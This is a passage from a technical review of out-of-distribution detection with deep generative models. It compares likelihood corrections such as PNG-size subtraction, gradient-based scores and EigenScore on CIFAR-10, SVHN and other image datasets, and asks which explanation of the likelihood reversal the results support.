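Separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN is also too easy a test to show which explanation is right. Rejecting images with small PNG files gives an AUROC of 0.923 without any generative model. Kim and Yoon's method corrected the ranking even when the flow received only noise instead of the image. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that most corrections rely on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood, so it is unsurprising that scores based on different explanations perform similarly.

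### Smooth backgrounds and fine detail

Cai and Li's own correction starts from a diagnosis that seems to contradict the local-detail account. Following Ren and colleagues, they think models rely too much on the background, which they describe as low-frequency content. They therefore give the model additional high-frequency content:

1. Convert the image to grey and blur it.
2. Subtract the blurred version from the grey one, which leaves mainly outlines and texture.
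3. Add the result to the image as a fourth channel, and train the model on all four channels.
4. Score a test image by its negative log-likelihood minus its PNG size.

The table compares this score with plain likelihood and with the PNG correction alone, for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | OOD images | Likelihood | PNG correction | PNG correction and extra channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | SVHN | 0.070 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
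| Glow | LSUN | 0.890 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.129 | 0.737 | 0.831 |
| PixelCNN++ | LSUN | 0.852 | 0.640 | 0.569 |
| Variational autoencoder | SVHN | 0.081 | 0.907 | 0.854 |
| Variational autoencoder | LSUN | 0.926 | 0.174 | 0.449 |

Most of the improvement on SVHN comes from subtracting the PNG size. The extra channel improves the result a little for Glow and more for PixelCNN++, but worsens it for the autoencoder. On LSUN's scene photographs, where plain likelihood works, the full method does much worse than likelihood with all three models. The extra channel raised Glow's average AUROC over nine OOD datasets from 0.727 to 0.802. Plain likelihood fails on seven of the nine, so this average mostly reflects how well a method undoes the reversal.

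The correction does not always worsen detection when likelihood already works. For an autoencoder trained on 128×128 face images, plain likelihood averaged 0.952 on four OOD datasets, and the full method averaged 0.984.

The two diagnoses agree about where the extra likelihood comes from. A smooth background looks like low-frequency content, but it gets a high likelihood because its fine detail is easy to predict. The smooth background and the predictable fine detail could therefore explain the sky's advantage over the fur equally well.

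Cai and Li think fine detail identifies an object, because it contains the outlines. Schirrmeister and colleagues disagree, because they regard low-level features as common to all photographs. The earlier Fourier experiment suggests that both can be right, since the likelihood depended on how much detail an image had at each scale, while whether the object was recognisable depended on where that detail was.

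The improvement from the extra channel doesn't settle this question. The channel is calculated from the image, so it adds no information, and a perfect model could predict it from the other three channels. Any benefit must come from a change in what an imperfect model learns. Cai and Li have some evidence of such a change in the autoencoder, which reconstructed the fine detail of FashionMNIST images more accurately after training with the channel. They report no comparable measurement for Glow or PixelCNN++.

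### Gradients and uncertainty

Other scores measure how much training on an image would change the model. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, start from the idea that one more training step should change a trained network a lot if the image is unfamiliar and hardly at all if it is familiar. For each layer, they compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's parameters and take the logarithm of its squared length. They then fit a Gaussian to each layer's values on held-out familiar images. A test image counts as unfamiliar if its values are improbable under these Gaussians.

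The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters does not depend on how the image is represented, because changing coordinates adds a term that depends on the image but not on the parameters. The gradient therefore avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density rankings depend on the choice of coordinates. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the BPD changed by between 0.18 and 1.76, depending on the image.

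If the choice of coordinates caused the reversal, a score that doesn't depend on coordinates should have a clear advantage. Dauncey and colleagues compared their gradient score, which doesn't depend on them, with the typicality test, which does. For single images under Glow, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.875 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.966 with the datasets swapped, while the typicality test had 0.860 and 0.983. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the gradient score had only 0.557 and the typicality test 0.901. The gradient score did better on most pairs of datasets under Glow, but the diffusion result shows that independence from coordinates doesn't guarantee an advantage.

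The experiment used only the last step of the diffusion model's variational bound, from the least noisy version of an image to the clean one, to save time. This step alone also gave the reversed ranking, which supports the idea that low noise levels can produce the reversal.

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model's uncertainty. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image, and the score estimates how widely they spread in the few directions where they vary most. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it reached 0.825 in the reversed direction and 0.991 in the other. After training on CIFAR-10, it also reached 0.885 on CelebA and 0.884 on CIFAR-100, where most scores do poorly.

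This score can work well even though the argument for it has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues show that a denoiser trained on familiar images makes larger errors on OOD images than a denoiser trained on those OOD images would. From this they conclude that the first denoiser makes larger errors on OOD images than on familiar ones. This does not follow, because house numbers can be so easy to denoise that even a denoiser trained on photographs does better on them than on photographs. The variational bound adds up these errors across noise levels, so if the conclusion held at every level, the bound could not give house numbers a higher average likelihood than photographs.

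### Partly trained models

In 2025, Montazeran and Köthe tested the layer-gradient score on Glow models at several stages of training. The table gives AUROCs for single images, with the number of passes through the training data in brackets.

| Trained on | OOD images | Partly trained | Fully trained (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (10) | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.865 (100) | 0.819 |
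| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.541 (100) | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.589 (100) | 0.700 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.895 (40) | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.955 (70) | 0.955 |

A model trained on Omniglot detected three other greyscale datasets perfectly after one pass through the training data. Partial training is often enough, but the best stage varies with the dataset, and someone building a detector without OOD images would have no obvious way to choose it. If the researchers picked each stage by its AUROC, the comparison is also biased towards the partly trained models.

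Montazeran and Köthe infer that detection relies mainly on low-level features such as colours and textures, which models learn early, but they did not directly test which features the gradients respond to. If they are right, this correction succeeds by using the same kind of features that other researchers blame for the reversal, so its success cannot mean that it has removed the influence of those features.

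### Predictions that separate the explanations

Detection in the non-reversed direction is a better test than undoing the reversal on SVHN, if the score and its thresholds are fixed in advance. It rules out scores that merely reward complexity, including LID alone, but not the typicality test, which works in both directions for CIFAR-10 and SVHN without any theory of why the likelihoods differ.

Datasets are harder to tell apart when their likelihoods overlap. With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test had an AUROC of only 0.368 on CelebA, and the layer-gradient method had 0.516. A score that separates such a pair must use information that the total likelihood does not contain.

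A model's own samples provide another test. If file size explained why clothing images score above the MNIST flow's generated digits, the complexity correction should reverse the order. It raised the AUROC only from 0.007 to 0.026, and the corrected AUROC for generated clothing against real digits was only 0.044. Likelihood combined with LID reached 0.999 in both cases, which favours an explanation based on the shape of the model's density over one based on image complexity. However, the likelihood ratio also passes this test, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000.

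None of these tests changes the supposed cause and observes the effect on the likelihood. Doubling the contrast of SVHN images did part of this and lowered their likelihoods to those of CIFAR-10. Higher contrast makes the images vary more widely but does not change the number of directions in which they vary, except where values are cut off at black or white. If LID estimates for these images stayed low even though their likelihood advantage disappeared, low dimension alone could not explain the high likelihood of the original SVHN images.
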